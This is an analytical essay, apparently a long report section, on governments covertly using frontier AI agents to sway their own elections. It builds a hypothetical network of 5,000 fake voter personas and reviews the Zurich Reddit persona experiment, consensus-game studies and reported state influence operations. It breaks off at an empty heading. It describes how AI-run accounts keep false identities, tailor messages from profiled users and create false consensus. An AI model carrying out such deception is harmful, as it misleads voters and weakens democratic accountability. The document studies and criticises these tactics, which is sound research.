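# Covert Government Use of Frontier AI to Sway Elections, and the Domestic Checks Against It

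## The scenario and the claims it rests on

Covert government persuasion is an attempt by a government to change its own citizens' political views or votes while hiding that it is the source. Governments can do this without AI, as when South Korean intelligence officers posted political comments online under false names before the country's 2012 presidential election. This work takes many people, but AI models can now do much of it, including writing the posts, keeping up the false identities and answering replies. A government that expects to lose an election could use such a model to stay in office, and the courts, legislatures and agencies meant to restrain it might find out too late or never.

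In this invented example, a president's party is about to lose its majority in the legislature, and about twenty districts could go either way. Six people in the president's office have access to one of the best AI models in the world. They direct it to run 5,000 social media accounts, each posing as a voter in one of those districts. One is a nurse who worries about the opposition candidate's hospital plan. Another is a retired welder who has voted for the opposition all his life and says he may stay at home this time. Real residents argue with the nurse and sympathise with the welder, and both accounts reply. None of the residents learns that a single AI system runs both accounts, or that the president's office controls it. On election day every ballot is genuine and officials count them correctly. The president's party keeps its majority by a few seats.

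The president in this scenario is already in office and heads the executive, the branch of government that carries out the law. In the United States, the executive includes the Justice Department and the FBI, which would ordinarily investigate a crime against voters. Here the suspect would be the president, to whom both agencies report.

The scenario excludes foreign interference, which has another country's government behind it. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), for example, reports that Russian operators used bots to inflate the audience for fabricated posts about Democratic candidates before the 2026 US midterms. The scenario also excludes tampering with vote counts, because it involves deceiving people before they vote and then counting their votes correctly. Open campaigning, with or without AI, is excluded too, because a government or party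 puts its own name on its arguments and voters can discount them as they please.

### Models, agents and bots

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are built around large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can produce fluent text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so it can take a series of actions towards a goal and change its plan as it goes.

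Agents are already a consumer product. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, available since December to anyone paying $20 a month, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes assistants that "take on ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before the user asks. These products are for chasing refunds and rearranging volunteer shifts, but keeping up a false persona takes some of the same abilities, chiefly remembering a job over a long period and acting through an account without new instructions at each step.

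METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how much an AI agent can do alone by its "time horizon", the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of frontier models doubled every four months on METR's original chart. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Models do worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

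A persuasion campaign involves both kinds of work. Replying plausibly to a stranger is a short task that current models can easily do. Working out which argument would win over a wavering voter in a particular district takes much more judgement, and the answer can't be checked automatically.

A bot is an account run by software, and bots vary widely in ability. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African politics, distinguishes automated botnets, sets of invented personas that human operators still largely direct, and groups of AI agents that adapt their behaviour with some autonomy. Older bot farms took a lot of labour, and their posts followed repetitive patterns that let researchers and platforms spot them, as The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) explains. The nurse and the welder belong to what can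 be called an AI-run account network, in which coordinated AI agents operate many online accounts that pose as separate people and need not repeat one another.

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift the opinions or behaviour of a public, often through false identities. It can use bots, paid humans or both. The Regulatory Review reports that in June 2026 OpenAI disclosed it had disrupted an operation in which Chinese operators used ChatGPT to write posts aimed at US opinion on tariffs, AI policy and data centres. OpenAI could see the misuse because it happened on its own service. It is harder to say whether the company could do the same if the customer were the US government.

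### From Clogger to the government scenario

The best-known early version of the idea did not involve a government. On May 16, 2023, at a US Senate hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether organisations could use language models to induce voters to behave in particular ways. Altman said that the possibility worried him. A few weeks later, in *Here's what it might look like if A.I. is deployed*, the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, both at Harvard, imagined a machine called Clogger (Fung and Lessig, 2023). A campaign buys Clogger from a company, and the machine's only objective is to maximise the chance that the campaign's candidate wins.

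Clogger would improve on existing political advertising in three ways. It would write separate messages for each voter, whereas a conventional campaign places a fairly small number of ads. It would use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a computer acts, gets feedback on what worked, and adjusts. It would also hold a running conversation with each voter, so a message in October could draw on their reply to one in August.

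Fung and Lessig infer from Clogger's single objective that its messages might not be political. It could bury the other side's message by sending likely opponents a stream of material about sport or entertainment. It could also manipulate people's social media groups so that their friends seemed to support its candidate. This is an early description of false consensus, the appearance that many independent people hold a view when one operator controls the accounts. The truth of Clogger's messages would be irrelevant to its objective, and because the system is a black box, nobody would know what strategies it had used.

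Parts of the scenario are optimistic about the technology. Reinforcement learning needs feedback, and the ballot is secret, so Clogger would never see how any particular person voted. It would have to learn from indirect signals such as clicks, replies and polls, and a message that attracts replies may not win votes. Newsroom America describes the same difficulty in AI training more widely. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

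However, Clogger would not need each message to be very persuasive. Fung and Lessig suggest a law requiring each message to disclose its purpose, and their sample disclaimer includes Clogger's estimate that the message will raise the chance of a vote for its candidate by 0.0002%. The figure is not really meant as a serious estimate, but it illustrates how small effects could add up. Read as percentage points, it comes to two extra votes per million messages. One message to each of 100 million voters would yield 200 votes. A hundred such messages to each voter would yield 20,000, but that total depends heavily on the assumption that the effects add up and do not wear off.

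Fung and Lessig expected an arms race. If the Republican campaign used Clogger, the Democratic one would need its own machine, "Dogger", and the client with the better software would win the presidency. They argue that such an election would no longer be democratic, even with the usual speeches, ads, voting and counting, because the winning content would have come from a machine with no political ideas. One objection is that consultants have tested messages for their power to win for decades, often with little regard for what the candidate believes. Fung and Lessig themselves present Clogger as an extension of techniques that campaigns have used since the early 2000s. The difference may be one of degree, in which case how much it matters depends largely on how well the machine works.

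In the government scenario, the machine's user is a government rather than a private campaign. Fung and Lessig come close to this when they imagine a winner who, once in office, has no agenda beyond holding on to power and chooses whatever policies the machine predicts will secure re-election. But both sides can buy their machine, Clogger, which offers some protection. An incumbent might have a model, or data about citizens, that the opposition cannot get. Fung and Lessig propose stronger privacy rules to deny the machine personal data, regulation by election commissions, and a ban on bots passing themselves off as people. These remedies look weaker against a government, because they all work best against a private campaign under a government willing to enforce the rules.

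Later work added the parts of the scenario that Clogger lacked. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, the research organisation Forethought added the small group, arguing that leaders who once needed many people to cooperate might have AI do the work instead, using capabilities that rivals and overseers lack. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) focused on the crowd in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science* that describes one operator running thousands of AI personas that coordinate among themselves. They also warned that official AI tools for countering propaganda could "suppress dissent or amplify incumbents."

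### The argument in five claims

The case for treating this as a serious danger comes down to five claims:

1. AI can move enough votes to change who wins.
2. It can do so undetected.
3. The operation needs few accomplices.
4. No institution would stop it in time.
5. The damage would not correct itself as ordinary policy failures do.

The full argument requires all five claims to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about 33% (0.8^5). But the claims are not independent. An operation with few accomplices is easier to keep secret, and institutions cannot act on something they have not noticed, so the claims about secrecy, accomplices and institutions probably tend to be true or false together. Persuasive power, however, makes secrecy harder, because a larger network reaches more voters but also leaves more for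 investigators to find.

How many votes are "enough" depends on the margin. In a district where 200,000 people vote and the result is 101,000 to 99,000, persuading 1,001 of the winner's supporters to switch sides reverses it. That is about half a percent of the voters. Persuading them to stay at home instead would take about twice as many people, because a switch also adds a vote to the other side. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *ai company insiders can bias models for election*, argues that US margins are so slim that malicious persuasion need not be very powerful to matter, though it concerns employees of an AI company rather than officials.

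Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, take the opposite view of AI's influence so far. They find that the large effects widely predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI, partly because mass persuasion is hard. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since an effect too small to notice across a country can still decide a close seat. But every party spends most heavily in close seats, and voters there hear the most from everyone else. Simon and Altay's evidence also comes from models that are now more than two years old, used mostly by people without state backing, so it is a good reason to distrust confident predictions but a weaker guide to what a frontier model could do in 2026.

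"Undetected" can mean that nobody notices a group of accounts is fake, or that nobody can show who runs it. Establishing who is behind a campaign is called attribution, and an incumbent may only need to prevent that. If a platform removes 5,000 fake voter accounts and the president's office, which ran them, blames a foreign power, the election can go ahead with the president still on the ballot.

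An operation with more accomplices is harder to keep secret, because people keep copies of messages, fall out with their superiors, or decide they object to the work. One that employs hundreds of people gives journalists and prosecutors hundreds of potential sources. Replacing most of the staff with AI agents removes most of those sources, but somebody must still choose the targets and obtain access to the model, and the company that supplies it may have its own records.

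The claim about institutions depends on the words "in time". Legislatures, courts, auditors, AI companies and social media platforms might all be able to uncover such a campaign eventually. But a court judgment two years after the vote would establish the truth when the winners were already halfway through their term and might have replaced some of the people investigating them.

Elections let voters correct a government's mistakes. When a government passes a bad tax law or neglects a safety rule, people feel the effects, complain, and can vote for somebody else. Covert persuasion interferes with that vote. If it works, the government that benefits can use its new term to entrench itself, making its own removal less likely. The LessWrong post points to US Supreme Court justices, who serve for life, and argues that even four to eight years would be long enough for a leader elected through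 disinformation to cause democratic decline. Still, one stolen election does not guarantee the next. A recession or a lost war can turn voters against a government no matter how many fake personas defend it, and a campaign that gains a party half a percentage point will not save it if it is ten points behind.

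## What counts as covert government persuasion

Governments talk to their citizens constantly, and much of this talk aims to change minds. A definition of covert government persuasion has to separate the president's 5,000 invented voters from a budget speech, a vaccination poster and a police officer working undercover. Four conditions do this, and a campaign has to meet all of them:

1. A state actor, or somebody acting for one, runs the campaign.
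2. The campaign targets the political views or votes of that state's own citizens.
3. It hides from them that the state is the source.
4. The people behind it intend to change those views or votes.

A campaign can meet the definition even if it fails. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Online Manipulation* that a person has been manipulated only if the attempt worked, which outsiders can rarely establish. They therefore study manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. The same approach suits elections, where nobody can check whether the invented nurse changed a particular vote.

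### What each condition excludes

Without the requirement of a state actor, the definition would include Clogger, an imaginary vote-winning machine bought by a private campaign, and Cambridge Analytica, the political advertising firm that by its own account set out to target voters' "inner demons". A contractor, a party volunteer or an AI agent acts for the state when officials direct the work, pay for it, or knowingly supply something that only the state has. A tax inspector who argues about politics under a false name at home is acting as a private citizen, not for the state. *Government Counterspeech*, an essay on US free speech law from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, draws a similar line between the government's speech and its officials' own, but concedes that the line is often blurry.

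The target has to be both domestic and political. Without these limits, the definition would also cover one country's interference in another's election, or a detective who poses as a buyer to catch a drug dealer. "Political" has to mean more than voting, though, because a campaign that makes people angrier about crime a year before an election may help the incumbent without mentioning a candidate.

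Without the hidden source, the definition would cover most of what governments say. R Street (2016), a US think tank, objects to a Labor Department campaign for a higher minimum wage and asks whether democracy benefits when officials spend taxpayers' money on shaping voters' opinions. That is a fair question, but it isn't about covert persuasion if the department campaigns in its own name. *Persuasion, Transparency, and Government Speech* (Lee, 2005) offers a good test of whether a source is hidden: would a reasonable recipient understand that the message came from the government? A poster on a ministry's wall passes this test even without a logo, but a message disclosed only in small print that nobody reads fails it.

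The intent condition excludes an analyst who uses a fake profile only to read an extremist forum. When an AI does the persuading, the intention can belong to the officials who use it. This matters because most philosophers think manipulation requires an intention and, as Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* observes, algorithms don't seem to have any. If the president's staff tell an AI agent to win twenty districts and it comes up with the nurse by itself, the condition is still met because the staff meant to change votes.

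### What is wrong with it

One answer is that covert persuasion bypasses the voter's judgement. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion, by contrast, openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion removes every acceptable option but leaves the victim aware of what is happening. They imagine someone who worries about gaining weight and is planning an evening of drinking. Knowing this, friends post articles about the calories in alcohol, expecting the drinker to see them. The drinker reads them and decides to stay sober. The articles are accurate, and the drinker would agree that the decision is a good one, but Susser and colleagues still count this as manipulation because the friends secretly inserted themselves into the decision.

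The nurse is a less obvious case. A voter who argues with her about hospitals knows that she is trying to change his mind, and he can weigh what she says, but he doesn't know who is really arguing with him or why. In a second example from Susser and colleagues, people who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want them to stop smoking. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, the influence would be hidden even though every smoker could see the picture. So influence can be hidden when it violates an assumption that people reasonably rely on, such as a voter's assumption that what looks like a neighbour's complaint about a hospital comes from a neighbour.

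In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation need not be hidden. A guilt trip is manipulative, and its target usually knows what is happening. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for a bad reason, which is that person's own mistake. That seems a strained description of most guilt trips. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains, the manipulator picks a method without caring whether it shows the target any real reason to act. This describes a vote-maximising machine well, since it would send a sound argument, a false rumour or football clips depending on which worked best. Klenk and Susser and colleagues would agree about the nurse but could disagree about a signed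 government campaign that uses whatever works. Klenk could call that campaign manipulative, while Susser and colleagues would first have to find something hidden in it.

Other philosophers think the wrong lies in deception. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) discusses an influential version by the political theorist Robert Goodin, who defines manipulation as power used deceptively and against what the target would otherwise have wanted. The nurse's readers are deceived, at least about who she is. But some of them may already support the president's party and vote exactly as they had planned. On Goodin's view, the posts haven't manipulated these voters, because they didn't work against what the voters wanted. Susser and colleagues think people can be manipulated and still act as they would have done anyway. The disagreement affects how many victims a campaign has, since many political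 messages reach people who already agree with them. It doesn't affect whether the campaign meets the four conditions, which concern what the officials were trying to do.

A government's campaign would be worse than an identical one run by a private company because it uses public power to influence the elections through which citizens are supposed to choose their government. Hidden influence and deception don't explain the difference, since both campaigns would involve them equally. *Government Counterspeech* quotes the legal scholar Thomas Emerson: "It is not the function of government to get itself reelected." Noggle warns that when governing elites manipulate the public, they may be moulding the opinion they are meant to answer to, and the consent that makes their rule legitimate loses its value.

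Gerrymandering, in which a ruling party redraws electoral districts to its own advantage, is a useful comparison. Noggle notes that it changes nobody's mind, and that if it is manipulative at all, it seems to remain so when done openly. The abuse lies in how the party uses its office. Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, also worries about political equality, because some people can afford these tools and know how to protect themselves from them, while others are exposed. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that objections to AI-driven influence are stronger when they concern the structure of society than when they concern what one actor does to another. Their argument fits a campaign made up of tiny effects. A voter who scrolled past one post by the invented welder has hardly suffered a serious wrong, but it is still alarming that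 the president's office can reach every wavering voter in twenty districts this way.

The argument from public power also has a gap, because it applies equally to a government that openly spends public money on its re-election and one that does so in secret. We need the other two arguments to explain why hiding the source makes things worse. I don't expect any one of the three to cover the whole case, because deception and hidden influence wrong each voter, while abuse of office wrongs the electorate as a whole.

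### Hard cases

Bots that post only true statements meet all four conditions. If the 5,000 accounts share only accurate hospital waiting times and correctly quoted speeches, their operators still choose which facts to share, and readers still believe that thousands of unconnected residents cared enough to share them. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, which is a good reason to define the campaign by its source, regardless of whether its posts are accurate.

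A government advertisement that discloses the government as its source falls outside the definition, even if a frontier model wrote a different version for every reader. A "made with AI" label is not sufficient disclosure because it does not identify who paid for the advertisement. An advertisement that names the government can still be an abuse of public money if its purpose is to re-elect the president.

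A health agency's unsigned vaccination messages are harder to classify. If the agency texts people the opening hours of a clinic and forgets to sign the message, most recipients will guess who sent it. If it invents mothers who describe their children's injections, it hides the source. But an agency that only wants people vaccinated is trying to influence their health rather than their politics, so even the invented mothers fall outside the definition unless they also praise the minister or campaign for a disputed vaccine mandate.

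That definition leaves out some ugly conduct. *Government Counterspeech* describes a hypothetical pandemic in which officials want people to wear masks and must decide how to respond to false claims online. Their options range from posting accurate information to hiring a company whose bots flood sceptics' conversations and insult them. The bots would be covert and abusive, but not necessarily aimed at anyone's vote. The US Government Accountability Office uses a broader category, "covert propaganda", which it has applied to a social media campaign by the Environmental Protection Agency.

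The health agency might also have a defence that the president lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems justified. An agency facing a deadly epidemic could make a similar argument, though it would have to show that honest messages would not work. A president who used this argument to justify a secret re-election campaign would benefit from their own decision that an emergency existed.

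When a government aims an operation abroad, it can be hard to tell whether it also intends to persuade its own citizens. For example, an army unit might run fake accounts to discredit a hostile foreign government, and newspapers at home might start quoting them. If the officers neither wanted nor encouraged this, they have not set out to persuade their own citizens, but they have if they notice that the coverage helps the president and start writing posts with that in mind. The posts might look much the same in both situations, so an investigator would need the unit's internal messages to tell them apart.

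US law once dealt with a related problem by restricting distribution. For more than sixty years, the Smith–Mundt Act barred the State Department and the Broadcasting Board of Governors, which ran the government's foreign broadcasting, from distributing their programmes inside the United States (Sager, 2015, *Apple Pie Propaganda?*). Congress lifted the ban in 2013. Sager recommends that these agencies clearly attribute whatever they distribute at home. With attribution, nobody needs to prove what officials intended. It suits broadcasters, but the army unit could not label its fake accounts without giving the operation away.

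A party-funded campaign that uses state data may or may not count as covert government persuasion. Suppose the ruling party obtains tax records from a ministry and uses them to identify worried homeowners. If it sends them leaflets in its own name, they know who is addressing them, and the offence is misuse of the records. If it uses fake neighbours to contact them, and officials knew what the records were for, the campaign meets all four conditions. If the party used fake neighbours but bought the data commercially, with no help or direction from officials, the campaign would be a private deception.

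A slanted official chatbot has a known source but a concealed purpose. For example, someone might ask the government's benefits assistant about pension reform and receive the case for the reform, presented as neutral information. Susser and colleagues could fairly call this manipulation, since people expect a benefits service to inform them. It still falls outside the definition, because users know whose chatbot it is and can allow for that, even if many won't. It would fall within the definition if the government secretly arranged for a private company's assistant to give the same slanted replies. A slant that arises by accident in training also lacks intent, at least until officials find out about it and decide to keep it.

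### Can voters simply discount it?

A sceptic might say that this puts too much weight on the source, because a good argument about hospitals is good whoever makes it. Governments have to persuade people in order to run a health campaign or defend a budget, and *Government Counterspeech* argues that every democracy tries to engineer public support for its decisions. Voters know this, and by now they expect politicians to exaggerate and strangers on the internet to be unreliable. Anonymous argument also has a respectable history in the United States, where the Federalist Papers defended the proposed constitution under a pseudonym.

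Voters trust some sources more than others. Suppose a voter gives a neighbour's account of the local hospital half the weight of something he saw himself, and gives the president's office a tenth. If the president's office poses as a local nurse online, it gets the neighbour's half. If the voter then hears about fake accounts and cuts every online stranger to a quarter, the president's office still gets more than twice the weight he would knowingly give it, while his real neighbours lose half of theirs. General suspicion therefore protects him only partly, and it leads him to undervalue what honest people tell him.

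A false identity hardly matters when voters can check the claim themselves. If an invented nurse points out an error in the opposition's hospital budget, a voter can check the sums. But an invented welder who says he has always voted for the opposition and may now stay at home offers no argument, so his post persuades only through who he seems to be. Covert persuasion does the most damage with messages like his, where the false identity is the only evidence.

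The Federalist Papers were anonymous too, but anonymity protects people whom the powerful might punish. A government has little need for that protection, and voters have good reason to punish it when it misbehaves. Lee argues that political accountability therefore requires governments, unlike private speakers, to make clear which messages are theirs. Otherwise they can borrow the authority of more respected sources and make their views seem more widely shared than they are. *Covert Coercion*, a 2025 note in the New York University Law Review, finds a related weakness in US free speech law. The judges and theorists who gave the government wide freedom to speak expected the democratic process to help prevent abuse, but that check is weak when the public can barely see the speech. It is even weaker in the president's case, because the nurse and the welder have been talking to the same voters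 who are supposed to punish the abuse.

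## Networks of AI-run accounts and false consensus

The nurse and the welder could sway a voter by argument, as when the nurse explains what is wrong with the opposition's hospital plan. They could also help create a false consensus, which takes many accounts. If dozens of residents who seem not to know each other share the nurse's worry, the voter may decide it is justified, whatever he thinks of her reasons.

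### How AI-run networks differ from copy-and-paste bots

Older botnets work by repetition. Their operators write a script, schedule the posts by hand and have many accounts publish or like the same material, so that a platform's ranking software counts it as popular and shows it to more people. Schroeder and colleagues call the newer, AI-run kind of network a "malicious AI swarm". They define it as a network whose agents keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adjust to people's responses as they come in, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

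An AI-run account can keep a consistent identity. If an account posing as a welder mentions a bad knee in June, the welder still has it in September, and a neighbour who scrolls back through the posts finds a consistent history. Agents can also adapt to each community, so a story about a hospital might focus on maternity beds in a parents' group and on broken ankles on a football forum. Because the accounts coordinate, one can raise a subject and others can take it up in different words, which looks much more like a real conversation than fifty copies of one post.

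Schroeder and colleagues also forecast that future swarms will test enormous numbers of message variants and spread the ones that get the best response. But a swarm, like Clogger, would have no way to measure how anyone voted.

Schroeder and colleagues compare this with a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which paid staff ran the accounts. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The article uses the case to illustrate the cost and slow pace of human work, which AI could overcome. A less worrying explanation is that most people don't change their vote because of a stranger's post. If so, an AI-run network active in thousands of local groups could reach more people but would still struggle to change their votes.

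Software can already run a campaign of this kind from start to finish in a simulation. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) built an artificial social media platform and ran influence campaigns on it with up to 100,000 agents, recording who saw which message and how far the population's beliefs moved. The researchers defined those beliefs as variables, so the result shows that the software works at that scale but can't show how real voters would respond.

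### The Reddit experiment

The closest thing to a public test of the argument route was a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 AI personas there, which posted more than 1,500 comments. Other models guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the replies could be tailored to them. At least some of the agents were instructed to disregard the ethics of what they were doing.

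Reddit later let the forum's moderators release the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 in the archive. The AI routinely used an invented life as evidence, as it had with the welder. It claimed an identity, such as a lawyer, a trauma counsellor or an immigrant, in about 43% of the comments, and appealed to personal experience in about 65%. About 75% appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, and only 4% cited formal credentials.

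Some 93% of the comments also contained disagreement or correction, though most conceded something as well. Jaidka and Ahmed report that human commenters on the forum disagree less and usually make no claim to authority. Their human baseline comes from earlier studies rather than the same discussions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An AI model labelled the comments, and people checked samples of its work. Jaidka and Ahmed list confirmation bias among the mental shortcuts that the comments most often exploited, but it ranked fifth of eight in their own counts, at 24%.

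Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view, and public reports credited AI-run accounts with between 6 and 12 deltas each. The people who awarded them had asked to be challenged, and some of the topics, such as the merits of Costco's chicken, had little to do with elections. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments, so they can't say whether the arguments would have won the deltas without the invented identities. Controlled experiments with one-to-one conversations are better evidence that a model's arguments can persuade people, because they compare people who talked to a model with people who didn't.

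The experiment also provides almost no evidence about false consensus. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so two personas hardly ever appeared in the same one, and no reader faced a crowd of them.

The researchers told the moderators about the project in March 2025, after the posting had finished, and the moderators told the public in April. Users objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules banned undisclosed bots, and that the accounts had posed as professionals and trauma victims while profiling the people they talked to. Some also doubted the science because the researchers couldn't be sure that everyone who replied was human. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper was withdrawn.

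These objections make better evidence harder to get. A realistic test of covert political persuasion would have to deceive voters much as a real campaign would, and few ethics committees will approve that now. Researchers have mostly turned to games and simulations.

### Does a crowd add anything?

Agreement among strangers is good evidence when the strangers are independent. Suppose a bad hospital plan is 1.5 times as likely as a sound one to draw a complaint from any given resident. One complaint should then multiply a voter's odds that the plan is bad by 1.5, and ten independent complaints should multiply them by about 58 (1.5^10). If the president's office wrote all ten, and would have done so whether the plan was bad or sound, they should not change the odds. A voter who can't tell the two cases apart may give the fake complaints as much weight as real ones.

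Real voters don't calculate like this, but Schroeder and colleagues argue that people follow their peers' norms more than evidence. Experiments have also shown that signs of popularity affect what people choose and how they rate it. None of this work tests AI agents, however, and the best recent experiment with agents and people in the same group was about a much less contentious subject than politics.

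In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 played a description game. In each round, players were paired at random, and both partners described the same abstract shape. Each then saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two were. After 40 rounds, Chen and colleagues measured how alike the whole group's descriptions had become. They varied how many of the 24 players were AI agents and didn't tell people which partners were human.

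| AI agents in the group | Final agreement, compared with all-human groups | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (12.5%) | 8% higher | Agents, though the difference could be chance |
| 8 (33.3%) | 23% lower | People |
| 12 (50%) | 14.5% lower | People |
| 18 (75%) | About 4% higher | People |

A few agents helped people agree on a description of their own. When a third or half of the players were agents, the group had trouble agreeing at all. When three quarters were agents, the group agreed again, but on the agents' kind of description. People who might have said that the shape looked like a sitting rabbit listed triangles and squares instead. They also reported agreeing less with the final description than people in groups with few agents did.

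Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to their starting with similar wording and changing it less than people did. The agents were not trying to persuade anyone. With eight agents in the group, instructing them to stick more firmly to their own descriptions weakened agreement further, but it more than doubled the ratio of their influence over the ideas in the result to their influence over its wording. Replacing them with a smaller model removed the disruption.

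Participants were less willing to copy a partner they believed to be an AI, except in groups where agents were the large majority. Chen and colleagues see this reluctance as a protection that people lose when agents are hidden. It would offer no protection in the president's campaign, because nobody suspects that the nurse is an AI.

A real campaign could match the experiment's proportions within a single discussion, though probably not across a whole district. Five thousand accounts spread evenly over twenty districts come to 250 per district, or about one for every 800 voters in a district where 200,000 people vote. But if ten of those accounts join a discussion of the local hospital that has twenty real participants, they make up a third of it. In the game, that share prevented agreement but did not create it. This might still suit an incumbent who only needs to discourage the opposition's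 supporters.

Chen and colleagues say their results measure the conditions under which swarms could steer a group, which seems too strong. Their players had no prior opinion about the shape, no party loyalty and every reason to match their partners, whereas a voter arguing about hospitals may already have an opinion, be loyal to a party and have reason not to agree. The experiment also used models from a single family and paired people at random, while real discussions include regular participants who have more influence.

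*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026), a simulation study published a month earlier, gives some reason to doubt that the number of accounts matters. In it, 12 AI agents playing ordinary users posted about questions such as whether platforms should label AI content, while planted accounts tried to shift their views. Some trials used one planted account and others used four, but the ordinary users saw the same number of planted posts either way. Without that control, a larger network could do better simply by reaching more people.

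Half of the 448 trials compared one account with four, and the four had no reliable advantage. On a scale from −3 to +3, the four accounts moved opinion 0.057 more than the single account in the main set of models and 0.040 less in a set of larger models. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The trials used only AI agents, and Usman and Williamson warn against reading the numbers as predictions about people. The design also left out most features of a crowd. Each simulated user saw one planted post and four ordinary ones per round, so it never saw two planted accounts agreeing side by side. The trials tested whether four accounts taking turns were more persuasive than one repeating itself, not whether a voter gives way when most of a discussion seems to be against him. The results still weaken the assumption that 5,000 accounts must be more persuasive than one because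 there are more of them, and much of a large network's advantage may come from reach.

### What states and their contractors have done

These experiments test what AI agents can do. The evidence that governments have used such agents on the public comes mainly from leaks, journalists and the AI companies.

The most ambitious system on record belongs to GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. Leaked internal documents suggest that it has used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Lawfare, whose podcast *Scaling Laws* discusses the documents (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of its targets and generates durable false personas. The system is similar to Clogger, but adds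 many false personas.

The case is especially relevant because Hong Kong is part of China. If Chinese officials directed the work there, they were covertly persuading people under their own rule, although not to win a competitive election. But the Hong Kong operation dates from the protests of 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so it can't have depended on anything like today's models. In its internal documents, the company may also exaggerate how well the product works, because it hopes to sell it.

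AI companies have different evidence because they can inspect how people use their models. The Chinese operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. Its operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms, and had it polish their reports to their superiors. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used fake journalists and a fake think tank as fronts. The Iranian campaign also posted comments in bulk. These campaigns relied only partly on the appearance of popular agreement, since a fake think tank makes claims look like expert opinion.

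*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes how Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model, Claude, to help set out the principles behind their influence operations and organise the Supreme Leader's funeral. It also describes how a former editor of a Russian state outlet in Moldova used Claude to produce articles. In these examples, AI does planning and writing for organisations that people still run.

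By September 2026 some operators had handed much more of the work to AI. The New York Times, in a story reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used freely downloadable Chinese models to build agents that opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. The campaigns were crude. Meta said in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, that it had not yet seen agents "deployed extensively at scale" by hostile groups. Both reports can be right if September's campaigns were early attempts.

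One of those campaigns was domestic. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents* reports that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, ran roughly 1,000 AI-operated accounts that posted about Israeli politics before the country's elections. Some supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and says it bought 10,000 accounts, got about 1,000 working, and was testing how people might misuse poorly protected models. Nothing in the report ties the accounts to the Israeli government, so they don't meet the definition of covert government persuasion. But a private firm with no frontier model of its own ran a fifth as many accounts as the president's 5,000.

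*Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reports that the US military wanted machine-learning technology to run propaganda campaigns overseas and "suppress dissenting arguments". This is evidence of government demand for such tools, although foreign audiences fall outside the scenario. A system that can imitate citizens of another country could presumably imitate Americans too.

### Did anyone change their mind?

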